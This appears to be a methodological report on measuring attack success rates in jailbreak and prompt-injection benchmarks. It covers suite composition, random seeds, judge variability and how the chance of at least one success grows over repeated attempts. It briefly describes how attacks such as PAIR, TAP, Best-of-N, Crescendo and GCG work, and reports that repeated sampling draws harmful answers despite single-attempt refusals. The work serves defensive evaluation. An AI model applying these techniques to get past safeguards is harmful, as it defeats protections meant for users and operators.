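The common remedy for duplicates and near-duplicates in AdvBench is a subset of 50 requests that Patrick Chao and colleagues made in 2023. Researchers still use it. For example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on it. The subset stops one popular request from being counted many times, but it is so small that an ASR of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) also objects that the subset has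 almost one request per topic, which makes results on any topic noisy.

Deleting duplicates usually loses information. If the filter team kept one wording of each of its twelve goals, its effective sample size would fall from 20 to 12. The deleted wordings were only partly redundant, so it would be better to keep them and correct for clustering. Deletion makes more sense when cases are plentiful. *Chain of Risk* (2026) removed near-duplicates from a pool drawn from seven public sources so that repeated templates would not give one source or style of attack too much weight. About 43,000 prompts remained.

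### The mix of categories and difficulty

A suite's overall ASR is a weighted average of the ASRs in its categories:

ASR = w₁ × ASR₁ + w₂ × ASR₂ + …, where the weights add up to 1

If the tester averages over cases, each category's weight is its share of the cases. If the tester averages over categories, every category has the same weight, however many cases it contains. The choice can decide which defence comes out ahead, as in this invented comparison of two filters:

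| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on fraud requests | 5% | 15% |
| ASR on malware requests | 30% | 10% |
| 80 fraud and 20 malware cases, averaged over cases | 10% | 14% |
| 20 fraud and 80 malware cases, averaged over cases | 25% | 11% |
| Either suite, averaged over categories | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Both suites have 100 cases, and neither filter changes between them. Filter A has the lower ASR whenever fraud makes up more than two-thirds of the weight.

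Averaging over cases is appropriate if the suite contains the categories in the proportions that matter, such as those in which attackers send them. Many suites instead have whatever proportions their authors found convenient, and averaging over categories at least keeps the largest category from dominating. The result is less precise, because a category with few cases has as much influence as one with many. For Filter A on the first suite, the standard error rises from 2.8 points to 5.3. Equal weights are also a judgement about what matters, and a hospital and a bank would have good reasons to choose different weights. Publishing the result for each category lets readers apply their own.

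The proportions can change even when a suite keeps its name. *SecOPD* (2026) lists 949 cases in version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo, up from 629 in the original paper. All 320 additional cases are in Workspace, whose share has grown from 38% to 59%. If attacks against a defence succeeded 2% of the time in Workspace and 20% elsewhere, the overall ASR would be 13.1% on the original suite and 9.4% on the later one. Researchers also select cases from within a version, as in *Render Before Reading* (2026), which reports results on 130 pairs of tasks from version 1.2.1. Saying that a defence was tested on AgentDojo therefore does not identify the cases used.

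Difficulty varies within categories too. Debenedetti and colleagues designed injected tasks that take one to twenty steps. They found that attacks rarely succeed when the goal is unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. Adding more such goals would lower an agent's ASR even if the agent itself did not change.

### Requests that break no rule

Content validity is the extent to which a test's items belong to the subject the test is supposed to cover. For a jailbreak suite, this means that answering each request would be a violation.

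Many of the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined fail this condition, since 31% to 52% of them "succeeded" without any jailbreak. The set has ten requests in each of 16 categories, and in some categories the unmodified requests succeeded up to 94% of the time. An earlier study had concluded from this set that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially vulnerable on political activities, even though OpenAI explicitly banned them, because the best attack succeeded on over 80% of the requests in that category.

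Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy that was probably in force at the time. Most of the requests asked whether a model *can* do something, such as write campaign scripts, and left out the details it would need to do it. A model that answers yes, or asks for more information, has done little or no political campaigning. Llama 3 refused the one request whose answer would clearly have broken the policy. The researchers discuss only these ten of the 160 requests in this detail, along with three examples about adult content, so the share of invalid requests in the whole set is unknown.

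Harmless requests raise the ASR and also hide differences between defences. Suppose a fraction v of the requests are harmless, every system answers them, and the judge counts each answer as a success. Then

measured ASR = v + (1 − v) × ASR on the harmful requests

With v = 30%, two systems with true rates of 5% and 15% would score 33.5% and 40.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, and both systems look far worse than they are. A developer could also improve a system's score by making it refuse the harmless requests, which would only make it less useful.

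Impossible requests cause the opposite error. No attack can succeed on them, so they make every defence look stronger. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that many earlier sets contain impossible requests and duplicates. Its own set has 100 distinct requests that a model could fulfil in text, 55 of them new. *HarmBench* (2024) removed or rewrote requests that people might plausibly make for good reasons. It also checked whether a search engine could supply the answers, which would make a jailbreak less harmful. In a small experiment, a search engine could answer 50% of the sampled AdvBench requests, but none of the HarmBench requests that came with added context.

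People can reasonably disagree about what belongs in a suite. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places, and recommend including only content that most or all developers would consider harmful. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) disputes some of the successes that AgentDojo counts. In one Slack task, an attack counts as successful once the agent calls a tool, even if the defence stops the tool from running, which is clearly a scoring error. The paper also excludes an injection that makes the agent recommend a particular place to travellers, because it leaks no data and does not change the agent's plan. That exclusion is harder to accept, since a hotel owner could profit from such an attack. Crossing makes these disputes matter more, because one injected task in the original Travel environment accounts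 for 20 cases.

### Narrow suites for narrow claims

A developer may reply that its suite is narrow because it makes only a narrow claim about robustness. A bank that wants to know whether its support bot will reveal account details doesn't need to test it with requests about explosives. The bank will learn more from a hundred varied attempts to extract account details than from ten attacks on each of ten risks.

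This is a good reply, and a narrow claim can even justify a tighter bound. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether to correct for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the data or designed the experiment, not on correlation alone. Suppose the filter team's claim covers only the twelve requests on its list, and its generator produced the five wordings of each independently at random. The twelve requests are then the whole population and only the wordings are a sample, so the team needs no correction for clustering by request. It can claim an average ASR below 4.9% for new wordings of those requests from the same generator. If the claim extends to other harmful requests, the twelve are a sample, and the bound is again roughly 13.9%, provided the team chose them at random from the wider population.

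The developer must therefore say which population the claim covers and how it chose the cases from that population. Readers also need the number of distinct goals and templates, the weight of each category, and any exclusions. Kaur's reporting template requires an estimate of ρ, or an upper limit on it. It also requires successes and trials to be counted in the same unit, so that nobody divides a count of requests by a count of responses.

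A clean result on one population places no limit on the failure rate in another unless some assumption links the two. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. Most of those users were not attackers, so the comparison cannot show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to measure this.

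## How random seeds and their balance change the score

The filter team reports using three seeds but does not say what the seeds changed. The seeds probably changed how the team's generator worded the attacks. In another test, each seed might produce a newly trained defence, so two tests that both use three seeds can measure quite different things.

### Four things a seed can fix

| Random step | What the seed fixes | What repeating the step measures |
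|---|---|---|
| Training the defence | Starting values of the model, order of the training examples | How much robustness varies between defences built by the same method |
| Searching for an attack | Starting point, candidates the attack tries | How much the result depends on the attacker's luck |
| Sampling the target's answer | Choice of each word | How consistently the target responds to one input |
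| Judging the answer | Verdict of a judge that is itself a language model | How consistently the judge rates one response |

To measure one of these, a tester has to hold the other three fixed or average over them. *SALSA* (2026) tests an attack in which a trained model generates text to add to harmful requests. The paper reports five runs that used the same trained model and differed only in the sampling seed. The average ASR was 98.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. This does not show how much the ASR would change if the attack model were retrained. The ASR also had little room to vary, since no run could exceed the average by more than 1.4 points.

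Which steps a tester should repeat depends on the claim. If the filter team only makes a claim about the filter it will deploy, it doesn't need to retrain anything. But if it publishes its tuning method and says other developers will get equally strong filters from it, the claim covers filters that nobody has trained yet, so the team would have to train several filters and test each one.

Fixing the settings does not always make a run repeatable. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, and at temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely word. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked two commercial models 20 harmless questions ten times each at temperature 0. Repeated answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

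### Cases and seeds in one formula

Suppose a tester runs n cases under each of s seeds, which gives ns results. A simple model of the result for case i under seed j is

yᵢⱼ = μ + cᵢ + tⱼ + rᵢⱼ

Here μ is the true ASR, cᵢ is how much easier or harder case i is than the average case, and tⱼ is how much seed j raises or lowers success on all cases together. The remainder, rᵢⱼ, covers everything particular to that case under that seed. If σc, σs and σr are the standard deviations of these three parts, and both cases and seeds are independent random draws, the measured ASR has the variance

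Var = σc²/n + σs²/s + σr²/(ns)

The standard error is the square root of this. The table uses σc = 0.30, σs = 0.06 and σr = 0.30, which would suit an ASR of about 24%.

| Cases | Seeds | σc²/n | σs²/s | σr²/(ns) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.00090 | 0.00120 | 0.00030 | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.00009 | 0.00120 | 0.00003 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00090 | 0.00036 | 0.00009 | 3.7 points |

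Going from 3 seeds to 10 reduces the standard error almost as much as going from 100 cases to 1,000, and takes a third as many runs. Adding cases does not remove the variation between seeds, so with three seeds the standard error cannot fall below 0.06/√3, or about 3.46 points. A tester who treated the 300 results in the first row as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.5 points, about half the correct figure.

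The middle term matters only if a seed shifts many cases in the same direction. A training seed can do this because every case is run against the same trained defence. An attack seed can too, if it determines a single perturbation that the attacker uses on every goal. A seed for sampling answers usually does not, because a lucky draw on one request does not affect the next. In that case σs is close to zero, the randomness is counted in σr, and adding cases reduces its effect on the standard error. With σs = 0 and 300 answers in total, running 300 cases once each gives a standard error of 2.4 points, while running 100 cases three times each gives 3.5.

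### Retraining the defence

The clearest recent evidence on training seeds comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on two ordinary, harmless sets of instructions. They trained each combination of model and instruction set five times with different seeds, then gave every resulting model 440 unsafe requests without any jailbreak. Their judge ran at temperature 0.

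In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters fulfilled 73% of the requests under one training seed and 82% under another. With 440 requests, random variation in the answers alone would give each score a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five scores would span less than 5 points on average. The training seed probably accounts for some of the 9-point gap, although the largest of many gaps can be expected to be large by chance. The main finding, that fine-tuning made both models substantially more harmful on both datasets, did not depend on the seed. Smaller effects were less reliable. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that Fraser and colleagues warn that a team with only one trained model could have concluded the opposite.

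Retrained image defences showed a larger spread several years earlier. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Adversarial defenses via a mixture of generators*, trained a group of neural networks to undo attacks on pictures of handwritten digits before a classifier read them. They repeated the training ten times for each of three versions of the defence:

| Attacks the defence had to undo | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean | Standard deviation |
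|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.6% | 83.6% | 74.2% | 8.0 points |
| 5 | 63.6% | 71.2% | 67.7% | 2.3 points |
| 9 | 60.9% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 2.1 points |

The paper labels the last column as standard errors, but recalculating from the ten runs shows that its values are standard deviations. The mean is therefore more precise than the label suggests. For three attacks, the standard deviation is 8.0 points, so the standard error of the mean is 8.0/√10, or about 2.5 points. A single newly trained defence could still easily score 8 points above or below the mean.

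### Repeating the attack

The attack's own randomness can have a tiny effect by comparison. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) ran a strong image attack four times against each of four fixed defences. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied between runs by at most 0.02 percentage points, or two of the 10,000 test pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 points. This consistency made it possible to detect that the new attack lowered robust accuracy by 0.13 to 0.15 points more than a standard one.

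Seeds may still matter for image classifiers despite this result, because Yang and colleagues never retrained the defences and so did not test the kind of variation that Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk found. A thorough search on a fixed classifier also tends to succeed on nearly the same pictures wherever it starts. Attacks that try a limited number of random rewordings on a language model do not have this tendency.

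### Repeating the answer

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests without jailbreaks to four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request under five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 answers in total. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help.

At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of requests received different labels under different seeds, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% did. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 partly to the way graphics processors round numbers and partly to the judge. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 requests that changed label at temperature 0 did so because of the judge alone.

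These percentages do not measure how much the overall refusal rate moved, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. They are more useful for finding out whether a model refuses a particular request. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the verdict from repeated answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is sensible for classifying individual requests, but a tester who only needs the average would do better to test new requests than to collect extra answers to the same ones, as the formula shows.

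The amount of variation also depends on which requests the suite contains. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material but none of those about self-harm were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers to a request received the same label. A suite with many borderline requests will therefore seem more sensitive to seeds than one whose requests nearly every model refuses.

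### The judge's randomness

A judge can change an ASR even when the attack and the target's answers stay the same. Monteuuis and colleagues give the example of ten responses, seven clearly harmful and three borderline. If the judge calls each borderline response harmful half the time, the ASR can range from 70% to 100%, with a one-in-eight chance of each extreme.

The researchers tested four jailbreaking methods against five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, repeating each attack under five seeds. PAIR keeps rewriting the request, TAP explores several lines of rewriting at once, Best-of-N tries many random variations, and Crescendo works up to the request over a conversation. The judges were two versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or harmful.

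They also asked the judge for several verdicts and counted an attack as successful only if every verdict was "harmful". Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. The stricter requirement made no difference when the judge was at temperature 0, which is strong evidence that the judge's randomness caused the fall. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1.0 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall was for Crescendo with ten verdicts, from 86% to 32%.

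Requiring all ten verdicts to agree exaggerates small inconsistencies. If a judge calls a response harmful with probability q, ten independent verdicts will all be "harmful" with probability q¹⁰, which is 35% for q = 0.9. The ASR could fall from 86% to 32% even if the judge still gave a "harmful" verdict about 91% of the time on responses it had called harmful at temperature 0. The paper's introduction describes the same 54 points as an increase in the ASR from a single verdict, but the detailed results show a decrease. With a single verdict, randomness could move the ASR either way, because the judge could call a response harmful when it would otherwise call it harmless, or vice versa.

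Setting the judge's temperature to 0 is still good practice, and Monteuuis and colleagues are right to ask researchers to report it. It makes verdicts repeatable, but a judge that mislabels a borderline answer will mislabel it the same way every time, and averaging over seeds can't correct that. The choice of judge can also change the result. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed at least once for 32% of requests with one judge and 27% with another.

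### Whether three seeds are enough

In *The Great Pretender*, the ASR varied by at most 20 points between attack seeds in most configurations. The exception was Best-of-N with the larger judge, where it varied by 50 points when the researchers required ten verdicts. These spreads look alarming, but the test used only ten prompts, so every prompt that changed outcome moved the ASR by 10 points. (An appendix gives the number as 1,000. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests, and ten is the number the researchers use when they explain the spread.)

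Chance alone could produce even the largest spread, without any seed being better overall than another. If each of ten prompts had an independent 50% chance of success in every run, the highest and lowest of five runs would differ by 50 points or more about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that a single run on ten prompts is unreliable, but it can't separate an effect of the seed from the effect of having so few prompts.

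Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging over at least three seeds when the exact ASR matters, which is a reasonable minimum. In the worked example, three seeds reduce the contribution of σs to the standard error from 6.0 points to 3.5. Their own ten-prompt test would still have been imprecise. With the same three standard deviations, its standard error would be 11.5 points with three seeds and 10.1 with ten.

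Three seeds also give a very poor estimate of how much results vary between seeds. So when that variation dominates, a 95% interval should extend 12.7 standard errors either way with two seeds, 4.30 with three, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten, instead of the usual 1.96. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports a two-seed check on a small add-on that makes language models less toxic, in which 18.3% of prompts led to toxic text under one seed and 19.1% under the other. These two results alone are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere between about 0.3 and 18 points. They are still enough to show that the add-on reduces toxicity, because the rate without it was over 92% under both seeds, more than 70 points higher.

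The same researchers behind the three-seed advice also consider it unnecessary to report the attack seed when the aim is only to rank attacks, because their rankings did not change between seeds. Other results make this hard to accept as a general rule. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) tests attacks that disturb a model's internal calculations. Its main results use one seed, 42, but an appendix repeats the test on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On one of its two measures of success, the results were:

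| Seed | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 66% | 42% | 24 points |
| 45 | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| 48 | 55% | 65% | −10 points |

The instruction-tuned model looks far more robust than the base model under seed 42 but less robust under seed 48. The average difference between the models is 6 points, with a 95% interval from about −36 to 48, so the results from the three seeds don't establish which model is more robust. The paper nevertheless describes the variation as not substantial. The other measure of success varied much less across seeds, with a range of 1 point for the base model and 6 points for the instruction-tuned model.

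### Balanced and unbalanced tests

A design is balanced if the tester runs every seed on the same cases, or at least on equally many comparable ones. Without balance, the overall ASR depends on how many cases each seed happened to receive. In this invented comparison, seed B produces much stronger attacks than seed A:

| | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| Successes under seed A | 9 of 180 (5%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
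| Successes under seed B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 45 of 180 (25%) |
| Pooled ASR | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 45 of 200 (22.5%) |
| ASR with equal weight for each seed | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Defence Y has a lower ASR than defence X under both seeds, but its pooled ASR is three times as high. This reversal when groups are combined is called Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because Y faced the stronger attacks in 90% of its cases and X in only 10%. An ordinary significance test on the pooled totals would give very strong but misleading evidence in favour of X (p < 0.0001).

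Giving each seed equal weight removes the distortion but does not make up for the missing cases. Defence X's 30% under seed B comes from 20 cases, and its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 12% to 54%. Defence Y does better under each seed, but neither difference is statistically significant. The test therefore has not shown which defence is better, and the tester should run the missing cases.

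Balanced tests can be crossed or nested. In a crossed design, every case runs under every seed. In a nested design, each seed has its own cases. The filter team's sixty results could come from twenty goals crossed with three seeds or from sixty goals nested within them, twenty to a seed. For a nested design with n cases in total, the variance is

Var = σc²/n + σs²/s + σr²/n

With the same three standard deviations as before, the standard error is 8.5 points for the crossed version and 6.5 for the nested one. Nesting gives a more precise average because it covers more goals with the same number of runs. However, if one seed has a higher ASR than another in a nested design, the tester can't tell whether it produced stronger attacks or was paired with easier goals. A crossed design can separate the two. Larsen's test was crossed, so it could show that the label for a given request changed with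 the seed.

Crossing helps a comparison between defences only if each seed represents the same thing for both. When two filters face the same attacks, generated under the same three seeds, the attacker's luck largely cancels out of the difference between their scores. But if the seeds control training, the first seed for one defence has nothing in common with the first seed for another, so matching them by number doesn't help.

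A result from sixty goals would be better for the filter team, because repeated runs of one goal are related cases. In either design, three seeds without a success are weak evidence about other seeds. Even if 63% of all seeds would lead to at least one success, there would be a 5% chance that three randomly chosen seeds would lead to none.

### Dropped runs and chosen seeds

A balanced plan can become unbalanced when some runs do not finish. An attack may run out of time or memory, or a commercial model may return an error. Suppose a tester plans 300 runs, 20 do not finish, and 28 of the remaining 280 succeed. The reported ASR would be 10.0%. The ASR for all 300 planned runs would be 9.3% (28/300) if every missing run had failed, or 16.0% (48/300) if every one had succeeded. Reporting both limits is simple and requires no assumption about why the runs stopped.

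Whether missing runs bias the score depends on why they are missing. Rerunning a case with the same seed after a power cut does no harm. Dropping attacks that ran out of time is riskier, because these may have been the longest and most elaborate ones. Keeping only the cases that finished under every seed restores balance, but the result then applies only to cases that are easy to finish. A team that discards a whole training run because the defence turned out badly is choosing its seeds by their results.

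Reporting only the best of several seeds can change a score by more than many published improvements. In the worked example with 100 cases, the ASR under a single seed has a standard deviation of √(0.06² + 0.30²/100), or 6.7 points, around the average over all seeds for those cases. The lowest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below that average, so a team that tried ten seeds and reported the lowest ASR would understate its ASR by about 10 points. With three seeds, it would understate it by nearly 6 points.

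Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk published all their repeated runs, so readers can see how much a single figure may mislead. The main text reports 84.4% accuracy for the standard form of the defence against three attacks. Two further training runs reached 74.1% and 82.7%. There is no sign that they selected the highest figure, and the first of three runs will be the highest a third of the time by chance.

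Looking for a generally good seed is unlikely to help. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five training seeds on ordinary language tasks and found that none, including the popular choice of 42, was consistently best. The variance in accuracy ranged from 0.07 on one task to 18.22 on another, or standard deviations of about 0.3 and 4.3 points. A team therefore can't infer from someone else's test that seeds will matter little in its own.

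A developer may have a good reason to train ten defences and deploy the best one. Users then care only about the robustness of the deployed defence. But part of its score probably comes from luck on the cases used to choose it, so the developer should test it again on new cases.

### Randomness the attacker cannot see

Some defences use randomness deliberately and keep the seed secret. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied defences that retrain the model on each incoming batch of pictures before labelling it. The attacker knows the retraining method and can imitate it, but doesn't know the random choices the defender will make.

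On handwritten digits, one attack reduced such a defence's robust accuracy to 10.97% when the researchers retrained the model with the attacker's randomness. Robust accuracy on the same attacked pictures was 79.37% when they used the defender's randomness. The results also varied little across five private seeds. A tester who saw only those five runs might reasonably have concluded that the secret seed made the defence strong and its score dependable.

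Chen and colleagues found that the attack was weak because it did not work against the range of models that retraining could produce. One of the models the attacker had built while preparing the attack still labelled 71.28% of the pictures correctly. They then used a version of the attack that concentrated on whichever of these models was most robust at the time, which cut robust accuracy to 6.17%, even when the defender kept its randomness private.

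Testing with the five private seeds measured how much the score varied for one fixed set of attacked pictures, but it could not show that a better set existed. Testers of a randomised defence should therefore build the attack to work across many of the defence's possible random choices, then score it under seeds not used to build it.

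## When several attempts count as one test

Suppose the filter team had run twenty attack goals under three seeds each, and six goals had each succeeded once. Averaging all sixty runs gives an ASR of 6/60, or 10%. Counting a goal as a success if any of its three runs succeeded gives 6/20, or 30%. Both are correct. The first estimates the chance that a single attempt works, and the second estimates the chance that an attacker who tries three times succeeds at least once. A common notation puts the number of attempts after an @ sign, so here ASR@1 is 10% and ASR@3 is 30%.

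### From one attempt to many

Take one goal, and let p be the probability that a single attempt at it succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success. The formula does not describe attacks such as PAIR, which use earlier failures to improve the next attempt and so change p.

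It is tempting to apply the formula to a whole suite by using the average ASR as p. That works only if every goal is equally hard. Both suites in this table have an ASR@1 of 10%:

| Attempts per goal | Every goal has p = 0.1 | A tenth of goals have p = 1, the rest p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10% |

In the second suite, the first attempt succeeds on every goal that any attempt could achieve, so repetition adds nothing. These two suites are the extremes for a given average success rate. The true ASR@k cannot be lower than ASR@1, because further attempts cannot undo a success. It cannot be higher than the value the formula gives for that average, because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is a concave function of p, and the average of a concave function never exceeds its value at the average (Jensen's inequality).

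Chouldechova and colleagues found that ASR@k can change a lot while ASR@1 hardly changes. They sampled 49 responses from Llama 2 models to each of 100 harmful requests, under 49 different sampling settings. ASR@1 stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but ASR@49 rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many of the easier requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none. A request with a 5% chance per response has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 responses.

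### The best of 392 responses

Some published studies compare an any-success figure for one attack with a single-attempt figure for another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison between the string-search attack GCG and Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the target model chooses its words. Generation Exploitation's developers had reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B for their method and 31% for GCG.

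For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search and then sampled one response. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The two percentages therefore don't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using the strings it tried during its search.

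A new jailbreak ought to beat plain repetition, since repetition alone can succeed so often. To measure how often, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests with the doubtful labels, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each. At a temperature of 2.0, which is unusually high, ASR@50 was 83%. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaks on the same requests, also with about 50 attempts each. The best scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The harmless requests in the set raise the scores of both repetition and jailbreaks, so they distort this comparison less than they distort the 83% itself.

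Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running language models. They sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, all three of their judges gave an ASR of 0%. With 100 answers per request, the results were:

| Judge | ASR@100 |
|---|---|
| Keyword check, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase | 100% |
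| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 model, which checks for refusal and rates how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |

Some of the answers that passed the keyword check were incoherent. An informal manual review estimated that the model eventually gave harmful answers to about 42% of the requests, even though its single-answer score was clean.

Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers as harmful. If these errors are independent, the measured ASR@1 will be about 1% and the ASR@100 about 63%. A judge that is accurate enough to score single answers may therefore be too inaccurate to score large numbers of attempts.

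### Rankings that depend on the budget

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the number and arrangement of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. They compared two attacks, rewriting and DeepInception, on 50 goals against the model Vicuna 7B. Rewriting has the target model rephrase the request over several rounds, while DeepInception places the request inside layered fiction.

| | Rewriting | DeepInception |
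|---|---|---|
| Original test | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) | 32% (one response) |
| Revised test | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) | 66% (five responses) |

Rewriting went from a 32-point lead to a 50-point deficit in the revised test, where it had both fewer responses and fewer starting points. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. The choice of 50 goals cannot easily explain gaps this large, but Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete experiment, so it is unknown how much the gaps would vary between runs. They claim no statistical significance.

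The DeepInception results also show the limits on ASR@k. If every goal were equally hard, an ASR@1 of 32% would give an ASR@5 of about 85%. The measured ASR@5 was lower, at 66%, as we would expect when some goals are much harder than others.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, tried to compare attacks fairly by giving each the same number of calls to the target, B. Every response from the target counts as a call, including refusals and responses the attack uses only to warm up. ASR@B is the share of goals for which at least one of the first B calls succeeds.

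They tested eleven attacks this way. On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the rewriting attack TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for the random-variation attack Best-of-N. After 100 calls, TAP had reached 91.5% and Best-of-N 96.0%. The evidence that TAP lost its lead is stronger than the evidence that Best-of-N overtook it, because an unpaired test of the final gap gives p ≈ 0.06. Both attacks faced the same requests, so a paired test could be more decisive.

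Attacks with equal access to the target can still differ in the resources they need. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in another task, reached an average ASR@100 of 98.7% across five models with an average of only 3.9 target calls per request. But its attacker model may rewrite a request up to ten times before sending anything to the target, so He and colleagues count attacker calls separately. They don't combine everything into one measure of computation, because outsiders can't see how much computation a closed model uses. Online services also limit requests and suspend accounts that look abusive, so an attacker with plenty of computing power may still run out of target calls. Their measure leaves out message length, the price of each call and the human effort of writing templates, and it doesn't yet cover attacks that unfold over a conversation.

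The benchmark *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) instead runs each attack with the settings from its original paper and reports the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) per query next to the ASR. This is a sensible way to check whether published results can be reproduced. The shared budget is better for finding out which attack is stronger when the attacker has limited access.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

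Attackers can automate thousands of attempts, but making that many at every goal in a suite is expensive for a tester. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER, which predicts ASR@N for a large N from a smaller number of attempts, n. It has three steps:

1. The tester makes n attempts at each goal and counts the successes.
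2. The method assumes that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It finds the values of α and β that make the observed counts most likely.
3. It averages (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution, which gives the share of goals that should survive N attempts.

For large N, the result is approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N⁻ᵅ

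where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of surviving goals shrinks as a power of N. If α is small, many goals have a success probability very close to zero, and the share shrinks slowly. The version of SABER that usually worked best starts from the measured ASR@n:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)ᵅ

For example, suppose ASR@100 is 70% and α is 0.3. After 100 attempts, the attack has failed on 30% of goals. Multiplying that share by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.50, leaves 15%, so the predicted ASR@1,000 is 85%.

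Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Across the twelve combinations, its predictions of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request were off by 1.66 points on average and 6.05 points at worst. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, was off by 12.04 points on average. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, this method estimates p as zero and predicts that further attempts will fail too. But when p is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail and less than a 1% chance that 1,000 do. In five of the combinations, the true ASR@1,000 was above 98%, which made large errors by SABER less likely. In the other seven, the average error was 2.3 points for SABER and 17.2 for the simpler method.

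It is less clear whether the method works far beyond 1,000 attempts. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked two Qwen models with 10,000 random variations of each of 400 AdvBench requests. As N grew, the share of surviving requests fell more and more steeply compared with the fixed power of N that the Beta distribution implies. Biroli proposes a different distribution, in which the logarithm of a request's success probability roughly follows a bell curve. Fitted to the first 100 variations, this distribution typically predicted the surviving share at larger budgets to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 for the two models.

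The size of the suite sets a limit whatever distribution is chosen. The surviving share in a suite is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over its goals. As N grows, the terms for easier goals vanish first, until the hardest goal accounts for nearly all of what remains. Beyond that point the curve describes that one goal and provides little information about the wider population of goals. Biroli found this break in the measured curves, and it came at larger budgets when the suite contained more goals. An earlier paper had interpreted such a break as a change in how attack success grows.

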